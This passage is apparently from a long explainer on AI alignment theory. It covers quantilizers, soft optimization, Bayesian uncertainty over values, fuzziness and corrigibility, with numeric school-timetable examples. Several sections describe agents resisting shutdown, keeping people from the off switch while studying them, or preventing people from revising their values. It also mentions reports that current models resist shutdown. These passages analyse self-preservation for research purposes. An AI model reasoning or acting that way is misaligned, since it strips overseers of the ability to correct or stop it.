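An expected-utility maximizer can beat every row of the table if it knows which timetable is harmful, because it skips that one and takes the next, for a true utility of almost 90. If it knows only that one timetable in 1,000 is harmful and considers each equally likely to be that one, it takes the timetable with the highest mark, expects a utility of 89 and gets −910.

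Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit on harm scores better on the proxy. The limit has to hold even if a single action causes all the harm, so the rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. The best it can do is raise the top-scoring actions to that ceiling and drop the rest, as a quantilizer does. One contributor to *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this proof the important part of her work, since the idea of staying close to a safe policy is common. Developers who train language models on people's ratings, for instance, add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Taylor's theorem implies that designers who know only that the base policy keeps harm low on average can't do better than a quantilizer.

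The guarantee depends heavily on γ, as MIRI acknowledges, and it weakens when the agent makes many decisions in a row. Suppose that teachers choose heavy drill one day in ten, independently each day, and that heavy drill scores highest. An agent that picks from the top tenth of options every morning drills heavily five days a week, which teachers would do about once in 100,000 weeks. If it takes five such days in a row to exhaust the children, the harm is 100,000 times as likely as under the teachers. An agent that picks from the top tenth of whole weekly timetables would choose such a week at most once in 10,000 weeks. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the rule to a standard model of step-by-step decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, but it assumes that each step's harm is independent of the other steps. That assumption fails here because the harm comes from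 five heavy days in a row.

MIRI also describes a problem that arises when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. If the teachers' harmful timetables are offset by wonderful ones, γ looks harmless on balance, but a quantilizer can multiply the harm without multiplying the benefit. LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

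### Setting the strength from the proxy's error

The best row in the table was the top 20%, but the school could find it only because the harm was known. Suppose instead that the designers know only that V overstates U by k points on average across the teachers' timetables, and the errors might be anywhere. An agent that picks from the top fraction q then has an expected true utility of at least 90 − 25q − k/q, where 90 − 25q is the average mark and k/q is the largest possible expected error. This minimum is highest when q is √k/5. If k is 4, the agent should pick from the top 40%, which guarantees an expected 70 points. If k is 1, it should pick from the top 20%, which guarantees 80, and if k is 0.25, it should pick from the top 10%, which guarantees 85.

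Demski finds this property appealing because an agent that is more certain about the utility function can optimize harder. The property also makes him doubt that any explicit representation of uncertainty, however accurate, justifies unlimited optimization. He adds that this account may be wrong and that, if it is, he would like to understand why.

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) develops the idea for agents that learn their goals. Such an agent first learns, from examples that people have labelled, a probability distribution over how valuable each policy is. The designers then test it on examples that they held back, which yields a limit on its average error over ordinary policies. For every possible way of choosing policies, the agent works out which true utilities are still compatible with that limit. The further it departs from ordinary policies,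 the more utilities remain compatible. Its final choice is the distribution over policies, p, that solves

maximize over p: min over U in G(p) of the expected value of U under p,

where G(p) is the set of compatible utilities. This is a minimum rule whose list of candidates grows as the agent optimizes harder, so that the agent itself has a reason to hold back.

If the limit is on the average distance between proxy and true utility, the solution is always a quantilizer, a result Gillen credits to Taylor. Gillen instead measures error by how improbable the true values are under the agent's distribution. The solution then sometimes excludes the very highest-scoring policies too, because their estimates are too noisy to trust.

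A loose limit makes the agent weaker than it needs to be. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits. The real rate is about 1.8%. In the school, if k is really 1 but the designers can prove only that it is at most 9, the agent picks from the top 60% instead of the top 20% and can count on 60 points instead of 80. One commenter thought people would always be tempted to let such an agent optimize a little harder. Gillen agrees that people will be tempted to bypass the cap, though perhaps less if it comes from theory than if someone picks it by hand.

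He also points out that people can label only the outcomes they can evaluate. If a situation never arises under ordinary policies, the limit on average error gives no useful information about it, and the agent has to rely on prior knowledge of how similar the situation is to familiar ones. The decision rule therefore depends on the prior at the extremes.

Another commenter observed that almost any method of restraining an agent is the best answer to some worst-case problem, just as almost any choice maximizes expected utility under some prior. The better description is the one that fits what designers know. A limit on average error allows either small errors everywhere or one enormous error at the top. To turn that limit into a mixture, as Armstrong recommends, designers would have to assign probabilities to these possibilities, and they may have no good basis for doing so.

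### What a designer must know for maximizing to be wrong

Later in 2023, Gillen and four colleagues took up this question at AI Safety Camp, where small teams spend a few months on a research project. They asked what an agent would have to know about the utility function for expected-utility maximization to be the wrong procedure from its designers' point of view. They grant in their *AISC team report* that an agent with ideal beliefs should maximize, so the question becomes how good the agent's beliefs are.

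One of their examples shows how much an agent's choices can depend on those beliefs. Each action has a true utility, and its proxy score is that utility plus a normally distributed error. The typical size of the error varies between actions, and the agent can't observe that size. A very high score is more likely to reflect a large error than a valuable action, so the expected true utility rises with the score up to a point and then falls back toward the average. An agent that knows this avoids the highest scores simply by maximizing expected utility. If it wrongly believed that the typical error was the same for every action, it would always prefer the higher score.

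Maximization goes wrong when the agent's beliefs are wrong and its choices are sensitive to the mistake. The *AISC team report* adds that an agent may have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values after deployment, unlike its beliefs about most other things. In another example, the team simulated safe actions, whose proxy scores followed true utility closely, and unsafe ones, whose scores revealed little about it. If the agent was wrong about which actions were safe, Goodhart's law could reappear, so the team considered quantilizers and similar rules. The team had not finished testing whether those rules do better.

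### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a strategy, which he calls chill optimization, that leaves the caution to the people who run the agent. They build the best proxy they can, let the agent maximize it, and stop as soon as true utility starts to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and begin again. They don't have to measure or specify true utility, as long as they can tell whether it is rising or falling.

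In his example of happiness and beauty, people who start with 3 of each would stop the agent just short of the best attainable state. If they start with 2 of each, they would stop it at a true utility of 6 instead of letting it continue to 4.25. The strategy doesn't guarantee improvement, because true utility may fall from the first step.

People may also notice too late. Those who started from 3 of each lose their whole gain if they don't react until happiness reaches 4. Neth warns that the effects of optimization can be delayed, and that true utility may fall for unrelated reasons. For example, a flu epidemic could set back the children's education in a year when extra practice was helping them.

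The strategy also requires that the agent let people stop it. In the example, the agent could still raise its proxy score when people want to stop it, so if it cares only about the proxy, it loses by stopping. Neth mentions evidence that some current language models resist shutdown, though it's unclear how much of that is role-play. He thinks this problem is arguably easier to solve than constructing the right proxy for every state of the world.

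An uncertain prior makes the agent easier to stop. Suppose that continuing is worth either 5 points or −5, that stopping is worth 0, and that the person in charge correctly judges which value continuing has nine times in ten. An agent that thinks the two values equally likely expects 0 points from continuing and 2 from letting the person decide. If it is 95% sure that continuing is good, it expects 4.5 points from continuing and 4.25 from letting the person decide, so it would rather not be interrupted. With these payoffs, it defers to the person only if its confidence that continuing is good is no higher than the person's reliability.

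## Is caution about extreme outcomes a human value or an admission of ignorance?

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it, and that reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain. Whether this is good depends on why its designers wanted caution. They may dislike extreme outcomes and would still dislike them if they knew everything, or they may have no objection to extreme outcomes but doubt that any measure of value is still reliable there.

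Two teachers at the school could oppose drilling all day for these different reasons. Anna wants the children to have music, friends and enough sleep as well as good marks. Maximizing one feature does harm by her values, as it does with Neth's happiness and beauty. Ben cares only about how much the children learn, and he thinks that after thousands of hours of practice papers the marks would no longer measure it. If the school had a perfect test, whose marks recorded exactly what a child had learned however much the child had drilled, Ben would drop his objection, but Anna would keep hers because the children would still lose sleep. Most people probably hold both objections to some degree, and may not know how much of their unease comes from each.

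### Belief or goal

An agent's caution can also be either a belief or part of its goal, and this needn't match its designers' reasons for wanting caution. The example that illustrated Armstrong's condition in *All I know is Goodhart* had a default, a moderate and a maximizing policy, which score 0, 6 and 10 on the proxy V. Adding the harmful gap W brings their true utilities to 0, 5 and −5. One agent is cautious because it believes the harmful gap is probably real. Another is cautious because its designers added the gap to its goal, so it maximizes V + W for that fixed W, whatever it learns about people. Both agents choose the moderate policy.

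Suppose that both agents then become certain that V is exact, so that U = V. The agent with the belief now expects 10 from the maximizing policy and takes it. The agent with the fixed penalty stays with the moderate policy, because its new belief is about what people want and its goal doesn't depend on that. The table shows what people get from each agent after this change, depending on whether V really is exact.

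| Form of caution | V really is exact | The harmful gap is real |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 10 | −5 |
| Fixed penalty in the goal | 6 | 5 |

The fixed penalty leaves people 4 points worse off when the agent is right and 10 points better off when it is wrong. It is the better choice if more than 4 in 14 (about 29%) of the agents that reach this certainty are mistaken. If the maximizing policy were worth −1,000 under the harmful gap, the penalty would leave people 1,005 points better off when the agent is wrong, and it would be the better choice even if only one agent in 250 were mistaken.

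Designers who treat a belief as a goal therefore get an agent that ignores evidence that caution is unnecessary. Treating a goal as a belief risks an agent that loses its caution when it is confidently wrong. Anna's objection is a real value, but it doesn't have to go into the goal, because an agent that learns well will find out that people want children to sleep, and that evidence will keep it cautious. The fixed penalty is meant to protect against an agent that learns badly. In Wei Dai's example, the designers gave a terrible kind of computation a value of 0 with no uncertainty, and a fixed penalty would have helped only if they had happened to penalize something that ruled the computation out.

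### Being sure and being right

Utilitarians have faced a similar choice about rules against lying and theft. They judge actions by their consequences, so they have no objection in principle to a lie that does enough good. But since John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, they have generally advised people to follow the ordinary rules, because people predict consequences badly, especially when their own interests are involved.

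Suppose that lying does more good than harm in one case in a thousand. A careful person recognizes every such case, but she also wrongly judges that she should lie in one in a hundred of the others. Out of 1,000 cases, she will feel sure that she should lie in about 11 and be right in one. Like Ben, she would give up her objection to a lie if she knew that it was harmless. But she has learned that she is usually wrong when she feels sure that she should lie, so she keeps the rule even then.

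An agent could hold its caution in the same way. If it concludes that V is exact, but knows that nine out of ten agents that reach this conclusion are wrong, it should expect −3.5 from the maximizing policy and 5.1 from the moderate one. Its caution is still a belief, and it remains justified despite the evidence that seemed to remove the reason for it. A person estimates her own reliability from a long record of other people's mistakes, but an agent would need a record of agents like itself, including some that went wrong at the extremes, and would have to accept that the record applied to it. It would also have to estimate its reliability using the same reasoning that might be unreliable.

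### Asking questions

An agent whose caution is a belief has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it thinks the harmful gap and no gap are equally probable. The moderate policy is then worth 5.5 on average and the maximizing policy 2.5. If the agent could find out whether the harmful gap exists before choosing, it would get 5 with the gap and 10 without it, an average of 7.5. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 points for the answer. The agent with the fixed penalty gains nothing from an answer, so it doesn't ask, and it doesn't change its policy if people volunteer the information.

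Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, builds on this advantage. CHAI studies assistance games, in which an agent tries to maximize a person's utility function without knowing it, and has to infer it from what the person does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. This Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed instruction tries to go anyway, but one that is trying to serve the mother's unknown utility function treats the barricade as evidence about it and stays home.

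In Russell's own description, quoted in the same blog post, the agent starts with a weak prior and gradually converges. As long as it can still learn something, it "will choose cautious actions, ask permission, observe more".

### An agent that expects to find out

Yudkowsky, of MIRI, objects that this kind of caution doesn't make an agent willing to be switched off, a difficulty he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten explains it with an agent that has three equally probable theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts on blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. If the agent picks one of the two remaining theories, it has an even chance of being right, and if it makes half of each product, it gets half the attainable value for certain. It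 does better to let people switch it off and pursue their own aims if they would achieve more than half of what it could have achieved had it known the right theory. With 100,000 equally probable theories instead of two, people would only have to achieve more than 0.001% of that.

This is CHAI's case for expecting the agent to defer. Yudkowsky replies that the agent could instead keep people away from the switch, study them until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. The agent would rate this option above all the others.

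For example, continuing was worth either 5 or −5 points to the undecided agent that people wanted to stop, and the agent expected 2 points from letting a person who is right nine times in ten decide. If it also expects that further study would make its own judgement correct 99 times in 100, then it expects 2.45 points from studying and deciding for itself. It would therefore rather not be stopped, as long as studying loses less than 0.45 points. It resists because of what it expects to learn, even though it is still completely undecided about whether continuing is good. If its judgement after studying is in fact correct only six times in ten, people get 0.5 points on average, instead of the 2 they would get if the person decided.

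Russell's answer, as the blog post reports it, draws on his analysis of the off switch, in which the agent can act, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a person veto it. The agent always prefers to announce, unless it is certain what the person will decide. If the action is only to keep observing and is certain to be harmless, Russell sees no problem, and if it might do harm, the agent has a reason to ask. The preference for announcing holds when the person's verdict is always right. If the person is wrong one time in ten, as in the example, the agent can gain by not offering the veto.

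He also thinks the paperclip story is unfair, since its agent becomes certain of something terrible only because its prior gives zero probability to every goal except three kinds of office supplies. Yudkowsky answers that an agent can stop exploring before it is certain. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, and because it can foresee that point, it protects itself in advance. He expects that by the time the agent stops, any learning rule anyone can now state would leave it with an average utility far from what people value.

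Russell adds that an agent whose final estimate is slightly wrong, so that people get 99.9% of the attainable utility, would still serve them far better than they could serve themselves. The blog post points out that such an agent would resist being switched off just as firmly as one with a terrible goal. Both can be true, and how much the resistance matters depends on where the error lies. If the agent's estimate is within a small margin of U at every outcome it could bring about, maximizing the estimate loses at most twice that margin. But an estimate can match U in 99.9% of familiar situations and be badly wrong in the remote ones that an optimizer seeks out, so maximizing it can lose everything. Goodhart's law is a reason to fear this second kind of error.

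The blog post does not judge between the two experts but suggests that they disagree mainly over whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky accepts that a good rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, so designers gain something by looking for one. A perfect rule would produce an agent that never needed correcting, but if one line of the rule's code were missing, the agent would not let anyone add it.

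The argument means that designers' knowledge of overoptimization, once added to the prior, holds the agent back only until the agent has learned what it can. That is what the designers want if the agent learns well, but if it doesn't, they have only gained time, which the agent may use to make itself harder to stop.

### Humility as something other than a probability

Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on alignment, describes an ideal agent that sees itself as its programmers do, as an incomplete system that may have design mistakes they want to fix. If it calculated that some action had enormous expected utility, it would suspect the calculation and check with the programmers before acting.

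Simple versions of uncertainty don't produce caution about extreme outcomes. An agent whose uncertainty isn't connected to anything it can observe averages over the possibilities and takes the action with the best average. If its designers connect the uncertainty to the programmers, a sufficiently advanced agent has a reason to take the programmers apart, learn all it can from them and then go ahead with optimizing. The programmers' own doubt is about the formula that connects the agent's utility to them, and that doubt "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

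A reader of the entry suggested a prior in which most candidate utility functions assign minus a billion to every outcome outside a small target, so that the agent could take only small steps until it was sure of the target. This would probably help at first, since disassembling the programmers would miss the target under most of the candidates. But the penalty also makes finding the target far more valuable, and the agent would stop taking small steps once it thought it had found the target. If it had found the wrong one, the prior would give it no further reason to hold back.

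The entry tentatively proposes having the agent imagine building another AI while prone to errors, and ask how it would want that AI to behave. It treats this principle as a second line of defense behind specific measures, such as a suspend button and conservative planning, because nobody could test something so general thoroughly enough to know that an agent that deferred at a modest level of intelligence would still defer at a higher one. A related Arbital entry says designers should aim for an agent with no incentive to deceive them, because an agent that searches for ways to deceive them is dangerous even if they expect the search to fail.

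*"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes corrigibility as "anti-natural". Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere have found corrigibility hard to define even in toy models. Designers can try to make an agent suspend its ordinary problem-solving whenever programmers step in to correct it, but the essay calls such exceptions much more fragile than a single consistent set of dispositions.

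*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is less pessimistic. It accepts that the concern has force, but argues that people don't need to build systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued extremely hard, particularly while AI systems have only intermediate capabilities. An agent that wants only to finish this term's timetable gains little from holding off its programmers for years while it studies them. How well this works depends on whether designers can specify goals that stay limited.

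### Doubt that no evidence removes

In the comments on Armstrong's 2019 post, Dai asked whether his proposal would have the same problem as the models examined by Jessica Taylor, who devised the quantilizer. She had considered several ways for an AI to represent people's uncertainty about their own utility functions and concluded that none would make it corrigible. Armstrong replied that he wasn't designing a corrigible agent. His aim was closer to a low-impact agent that considers a wide enough range of possible utilities to include a decent one, and so doesn't maximize a narrow V. Unlike the models Taylor examined, his approach didn't assume that people know their utility functions, or that observing them for long enough would produce a single answer.

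He called what remains "fuzziness" and explained it in a follow-up post, *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*. He imagines a woman who has never thought about population ethics, the question of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. An AI system runs 100 reasonable simulations of her learning about it, each presenting the subject slightly differently. In 45 of them she becomes a total utilitarian, who ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare. In 15 she ranks them by average welfare, and in 40 she settles on a compromise. Even with complete information about her possible opinions, the system has no single opinion to act on. The scores below are invented.

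| World | Total welfare | Average welfare | Compromise | Weighted 45-15-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast population, lives barely worth living | 100 | 0 | 40 | 61 |
| Large population, good lives | 50 | 60 | 100 | 71.5 |
| Small population, superb lives | 0 | 100 | 30 | 27 |

If the designers replace her views with the most common one, the agent creates the vast population. If they weight the three views by how often she reached them, it creates the large population with good lives. Armstrong also considers giving the views equal weight, or combining them with a soft minimum, and regards all of these as legitimate. The weighted column looks just like a mixture over uncertain utilities, but further evidence won't shift its weights, because they don't represent anything the agent has yet to learn.

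Armstrong gives three reasons for adding fuzziness. Designers may think it is the best way to settle competing values. They may want to cover an uncertainty that would be too dangerous for the AI to resolve. Or they may add it purely to prevent Goodhart problems, without believing that the fuzziness is real. The resulting caution is a human value only in the first case. In the other two, the designers knowingly write their ignorance into the goal as if it were a value, as they did for the agent with the fixed penalty. In his earlier post, Armstrong said the important thing was to model his uncertainty and overconfidence correctly. He now says this is merely useful, and that designers have to get the fuzziness right for its own sake, along with the properties they want when an AI extends their examples to new cases.

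Armstrong returns to his comparison with a neural network that learns to recognize dogs, and points out that people would label some images wrongly, such as one of a close friend holding a sign that said "Help! they'll let me go if you label this image as a dog". To learn what people mean by "dog", the network must sometimes label images differently than they would, and its programmers have to choose how tightly to draw the boundary around their examples. He doubts that any Bayesian framework describes this well, since the network builds a concept that nobody had before, rather than reducing anyone's uncertainty.

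A commenter on *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* thought that the term "moral uncertainty" might already cover all this. Another saw a resemblance to fuzzy sets, which things can belong to by degrees, as when 70% of the scenes that could have produced a blurry photo contain a cat and 30% a dog. A third noted that Armstrong had elsewhere recommended avoiding ambiguous, distant situations by default. That advice is in tension with his account of fuzziness, which gives the agent a way to score those situations and so a reason to enter them.

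### What a permanently fuzzy goal wastes

Dai objected that a goal that stays fuzzy would waste resources on values people don't have. Armstrong confirmed that the fuzziness would never be fully resolved. He meant his approach to stop optimization from ending in disaster, and he was working separately on ways to find out what people actually value.

In Armstrong's model with 1,005 variables, the agent that maximized the expected mean put two-thirds of its budget into the 1,000 variables it was unsure of. If it could never learn which 100 of them matter, 60% of its budget would go to things nobody wants.

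How much this matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Part of Armstrong's answer was that human values have diminishing returns to resources. In the table, everything people value is a single good, and the agent wastes 60% of its resources. The alternative is to choose the single best candidate for U, which yields the full value if it is right and nothing if it leads to disaster.

| How value grows with resources | Value left after wasting 60% | Fuzzy goal is better if the chance of disaster exceeds |
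|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 40% | 60% |
| As the square root | 63% | 37% |
| As the logarithm, from 1 unit to 10²⁰ | 98% | 2% |

The other part of his answer was that even without diminishing returns, the loss can be acceptable if maximizing a sharply defined goal would probably go wrong. In the top row, which shows this case, the chance of disaster has to be above 60% for the loss to be acceptable. With logarithmic returns, the agent could waste 99.9% of its resources and still achieve 85% of the attainable value, so Dai's objection is much weaker for people with such values. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good has values closer to the top row, and for them the waste is a serious loss.

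Dai also thought that the agent would obstruct people who wanted to resolve doubts about their own values. If the parents at the school finally agreed how much music matters compared with marks, their values would no longer match the weights in the agent's goal, and they would want to change the agent or shut it down. The agent would foresee this and have a reason to prevent the agreement. People could avoid the waste by shutting the agent down before it had used up most of the resources, but Dai pointed out that its safety would then depend mostly on their ability to shut it down.

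Armstrong said he was pursuing both the fuzzy goal and the search for people's actual values, to see which turned out more promising. Once the search had gone as far as it could, designers could accept the known loss from any remaining fuzziness. The resulting goal would still reflect some ignorance, but designers would have chosen how much to leave by weighing the waste against the risk of disaster.

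## Is the built-in knowledge just another proxy that can be wrong?

Designers who build caution into a prior over values have to specify the candidate utilities, their probabilities and the facts that shift those probabilities. The agent then maximizes the resulting average utility as hard as it can. Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* describes the worry that this average is just another proxy.

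Demski questions whether averaging several somewhat wrong functions removes the danger of optimizing just one. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization, but he sees this as only a difference of degree and suspects that the average would fail about as badly if optimized hard enough. He also thinks the agent has little incentive to hedge, since it will still do something terrible by the standards of one candidate function in return for a moderate gain under many others.

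Averaging cancels some errors. If 100 candidates' scores for an outcome are each off by about 10 points in random directions, their average is off by about 1 point. But if all 100 candidates leave out sleep, the average does too. Armstrong replied in the comments that designers have to include the right kind of information. He thought he and Demski agreed that this reduces the problem, though "it's not clear whether it can be completely resolved".

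### When the truth is not among the candidates

Most guarantees about Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Demski doubts that this holds for values. The agent is a small part of the world, so it can't contain a model of everything that matters, and people may not have a utility function for any hypothesis to match.

Without realizability, an agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose the timetable agent has two candidates. In one, parents choose marks over music 60% of the time, and in the other, 40%. In fact, they choose each half the time. Each choice multiplies the agent's odds by 1.5 in favor of one candidate or the other. After 10,000 choices, one side could easily be ahead by 100, which would make the agent sure of that candidate at odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Later it may become just as sure of the other.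 It never concludes that the parents are evenly torn, because neither candidate includes that possibility.

Armstrong agrees that his approach needs realizability. He secures it by defining the desired utility as whatever a specified process constructs from observations of people, so the correct utility is in the set of candidates by definition. That set has to be enormous, and designers have to choose "normative assumptions", which determine how an observation of a person changes the estimate of that person's values. He adds that designers needn't foresee every future problem, as long as their definition will identify a problem when it arises.

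Demski expected methods that don't assume realizability to give a more robust process, though he said he hadn't fully absorbed Armstrong's point and might change his mind. Armstrong's definition meets the formal requirement, but the designers' possible error moves from the list of candidates to the normative assumptions. If those assumptions are bad, the process constructs the wrong utility, and the agent has no other standard for detecting the mistake.

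### Estimates that stay wrong

An agent is calibrated if its estimates are right on average at every level, so that the timetables it scores at 80 are worth 80 on average. Demski argues that calibration does more than Bayesian updating to prevent regressional failure, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In his example, options that an agent scores above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner lowers their scores, and the options it then ranks highest score about 0.989.

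A Bayesian agent can get the same disappointing results and fail to adjust. Suppose the true worth of timetables varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the agent's prior puts the standard deviation of the measurement noise at 5 and rules out anything larger. It expects a timetable that looks 30 points better than average to be 24 points better. If the noise is really 20, such timetables are only 6 points better on average, but the agent will go on expecting 24 however many it tries. This particular mistake doesn't change how the timetables rank, but it can still cause bad decisions. For example, the agent would give up 10 points to keep access to a timetable that is worth 6.

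Armstrong's comment doesn't discuss calibration, but Demski sees a hint of it in the grid robot, which noticed that its designers always underestimated and raised their figure from one in six to one in three. Demski is inclined to accept Armstrong's claim that properly accounting for uncertainty removes the problem, as long as the accounting includes calibration and the claim covers only the regressional kind. Calibration doesn't solve the extremal kind, because the agent has seen too few extreme cases to correct its estimates of them.

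### Losing the vote

Demski argues that a broad prior isn't made safe by giving the true utility a reasonable weight, because any weight below one half guarantees nothing. Suppose each candidate utility scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the true utility U has probability p. If one outcome is perfect under every other candidate and worthless under U, its average score is 1 − p. The best outcome for U might be worthless under all the others, so its average score is only p. If p is below one half, the agent chooses the first outcome, which has no value to people.

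When p is above one half, people are guaranteed some value. The agent can always reach an average score of at least p, and the other candidates can contribute at most 1 − p to that average, so U must score at least (2p − 1)/p. This minimum is one-third when p is 60% and eight-ninths when p is 90%.

Armstrong answered that the bound is correct only if U is roughly linear in resources. In the table, an agent divides a budget between U and one rival candidate, and both gain from resources in the same way.

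| Weight on U | Share for U, linear returns | Share for U, square-root returns | Share for U, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 31% | 40% |
| 10% | 0 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01% | 1% |

Diminishing returns alone protect an unlikely candidate poorly, as the square-root column shows. The logarithm protects it much better because its value falls without limit as the share approaches zero. This is closer to Armstrong's idea that U should fall steeply if a key variable is lost.

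Demski agreed that some further assumption is necessary but was reluctant to make it about resources, since candidates can conflict in other ways. He expects the plausible candidates to score familiar situations similarly, because people's feedback covers those, and unfamiliar ones differently. A strong optimizer searches the unfamiliar ones for extreme scores, and may find an outcome that most candidates rate very highly and a few rate very low. Those few are still in the prior, but "they just happen to be out-voted".

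He mentions a weighted product as an alternative to the average. The agent raises each candidate's score to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, so an outcome that scores zero under any candidate scores zero overall. With the 90/10 prior at the school, drilling all day scores 72 and some extra practice scores 69, so the agent still drills. It would switch to extra practice if drilling's score under U₂ were below about 6 instead of 10, whereas an agent that uses the average would switch only if that score were below −120.

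Demski suspects that the product has problems, one of which is that each candidate needs a meaningful zero. Maximizing a weighted product is the same as maximizing the weighted average of the candidates' logarithms, so the proposal amounts to an ordinary mixture of utilities with steep losses, which is what Armstrong recommends.

A commenter proposed weakening realizability to require only that, for each thing people would veto, at least one candidate vetoes it too. In a mixture, though, a veto is only a low score, and the agent overrides it if the other candidates gain enough. A candidate with a weight of 1% can block an action only if its loss is more than 99 times the average gain of the others. Demski ended by saying that the case for expected-utility maximization was unclear and ought to be clear, but that he wasn't calling it wrong.

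### Goodhart's law one level up

Demski's objection applies to knowledge about overoptimization as much as to any other part of the prior. An agent that has absorbed Armstrong's fact maximizes V + W′, where W′ is the average of the gaps that the fact leaves possible, and V + W′ is as much a proxy as V was. The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent ought to maximize expected utility under ideal beliefs, but it has only an estimate of those beliefs, so it maximizes under that instead. Any beliefs it had about how the estimate might be wrong would also be an estimate, and the problem would recur at a third level.

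The team suspects that levels beyond the first don't help, because the agent has already put everything it knows into the first estimate, but they hope the first level reduces the harm. Their best guess is that the prior must contain everything the designers know about where the proxy stops tracking true utility, with rules such as "don't kill people" as an extreme case. They say they are still confused about what makes such a prior correct.

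For *All I know is Goodhart*, the designers have to specify four things.

- The candidates: a gap that the designers leave out of the prior has probability zero, and no fact about overoptimization can bring it back.
- The default policy: in the example with three policies, the default was worth 0 and the maximizing policy −5 under the harmful gap. If the default is really worth −6, the statement that maximizing is worse is false, and an agent that is certain of it discards the real gap.
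- How firmly the agent holds the fact: in the same example, any probability above 11/21 has the same effect as certainty, and any lower probability leaves the agent maximizing.
- Which policies the fact covers: Armstrong's version covers only the maximizing policy. A commenter suggested extending it to every policy that scores too high on V, but wondered whether this was just a complicated way to describe a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough score.

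Someone has to decide what value of V counts as too high. In the example, if the limit is between 6 and 10, the agent chooses the moderate policy. If it is below 6, the fact covers the moderate policy too, so the agent stays with the default and gets 0 instead of 5.

### What wrong caution costs

The three-policy example also shows how much is lost from each mistake. The table compares an agent that is certain of the fact, and so chooses the moderate policy, with one that ignores it and maximizes V. Each loss is relative to the best policy under the real gap.

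| Real gap | Best policy | Loss of the cautious agent | Loss of the maximizing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Moderate (5) | 0 | 10 |
| None | Maximizing (10) | 4 | 0 |
| Helpful | Maximizing (25) | 18 | 0 |

An agent loses 4 or 18 points if it is cautious when it doesn't need to be, and 10 points if it isn't cautious when it should be. If the three gaps are equally probable and the designers' warning contains no information, the cautious agent loses 7.3 points on average and the maximizing agent loses 3.3. Adding caution to the prior therefore improves the proxy only if the designers are right often enough.

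The cautious agent is still safer in this example. It gets 5, 6 or 7, always better than the default, while the maximizing agent can end at −5. This depends on the moderate policy really being moderate. Under the fourth gap it isn't, and it is worth −2.

People can also recover more easily from an agent's needless caution than from its overconfidence. If a cautious agent runs a nail factory below capacity, the owners can see the unfilled orders and give the agent better information. They can't do this once an overconfident agent controls the world's metal. The difference matters less when delay does lasting harm, for example if the cautious agent declines to develop a medicine that people need this year.

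### Errors that rescale and errors that ruin

Designers should therefore want a specification in which mistakes do little harm. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong claims to have found one, at least for certain kinds of mistake, because miscounting the valuable, necessary or dangerous variables only rescales parts of his utility. He contrasts this with the usual situation in AI alignment, where sloppiness almost always guarantees disaster.

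This tolerance for wrong numbers has limits, because the harm grows roughly in proportion to the error. A dangerous variable at level c subtracts e^(−c) points, and the agent lets it fall until the loss, as the agent weighs it, cancels the gain. If the designers set the variable's weight at half the correct value, the agent lets it fall about 0.7 further than it should and accepts harm up to twice as large as the gain. If the weight is a hundredth of the correct value, the variable falls 4.6 further and the harm can be 100 times the gain.

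Leaving a variable out can do far more harm. If the missing variable is necessary, the agent may sacrifice it for even a small gain elsewhere, and the total of the valuable variables then no longer matters. Putting a variable in the wrong group can be as bad. If the school's designers list mood as valuable instead of dangerous, with a weight of one half, the agent calculates that a fall in mood from 2 to −10 loses 6 points, when the true loss is about 22,000.

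The table sorts the mistakes designers could make about Armstrong's list of variables and his fact about maximizing. The limits it gives for the fact come from the three-policy example.

| What designers specify | Mistake with a limited cost | Mistake that can be ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Listing one that nobody cares about | Omitting one that people need |
| Groups | Listing a valuable variable as dangerous | Listing a dangerous variable as valuable |
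| Numbers in each group | Being wrong by a factor of two | Putting the number of necessary variables at zero |
| Default policy | Misjudging its worth by less than 5 points | Choosing one worse than maximizing |
| Strength of the fact | 60% when 95% was right | Anything below the threshold |
| Policies covered | Covering some harmless ones | Missing a harmful one that scores nearly as high |

When designers choose which variables, groups and policies to cover, making the agent too cautious does less harm than making it not cautious enough. Designers who are unsure whether a variable matters should therefore list it. Long lists can waste resources, as when the agent in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* spent most of its budget on variables that people didn't care about, but that waste doesn't leave people worse off than when they started.

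### Broad and narrow utilities

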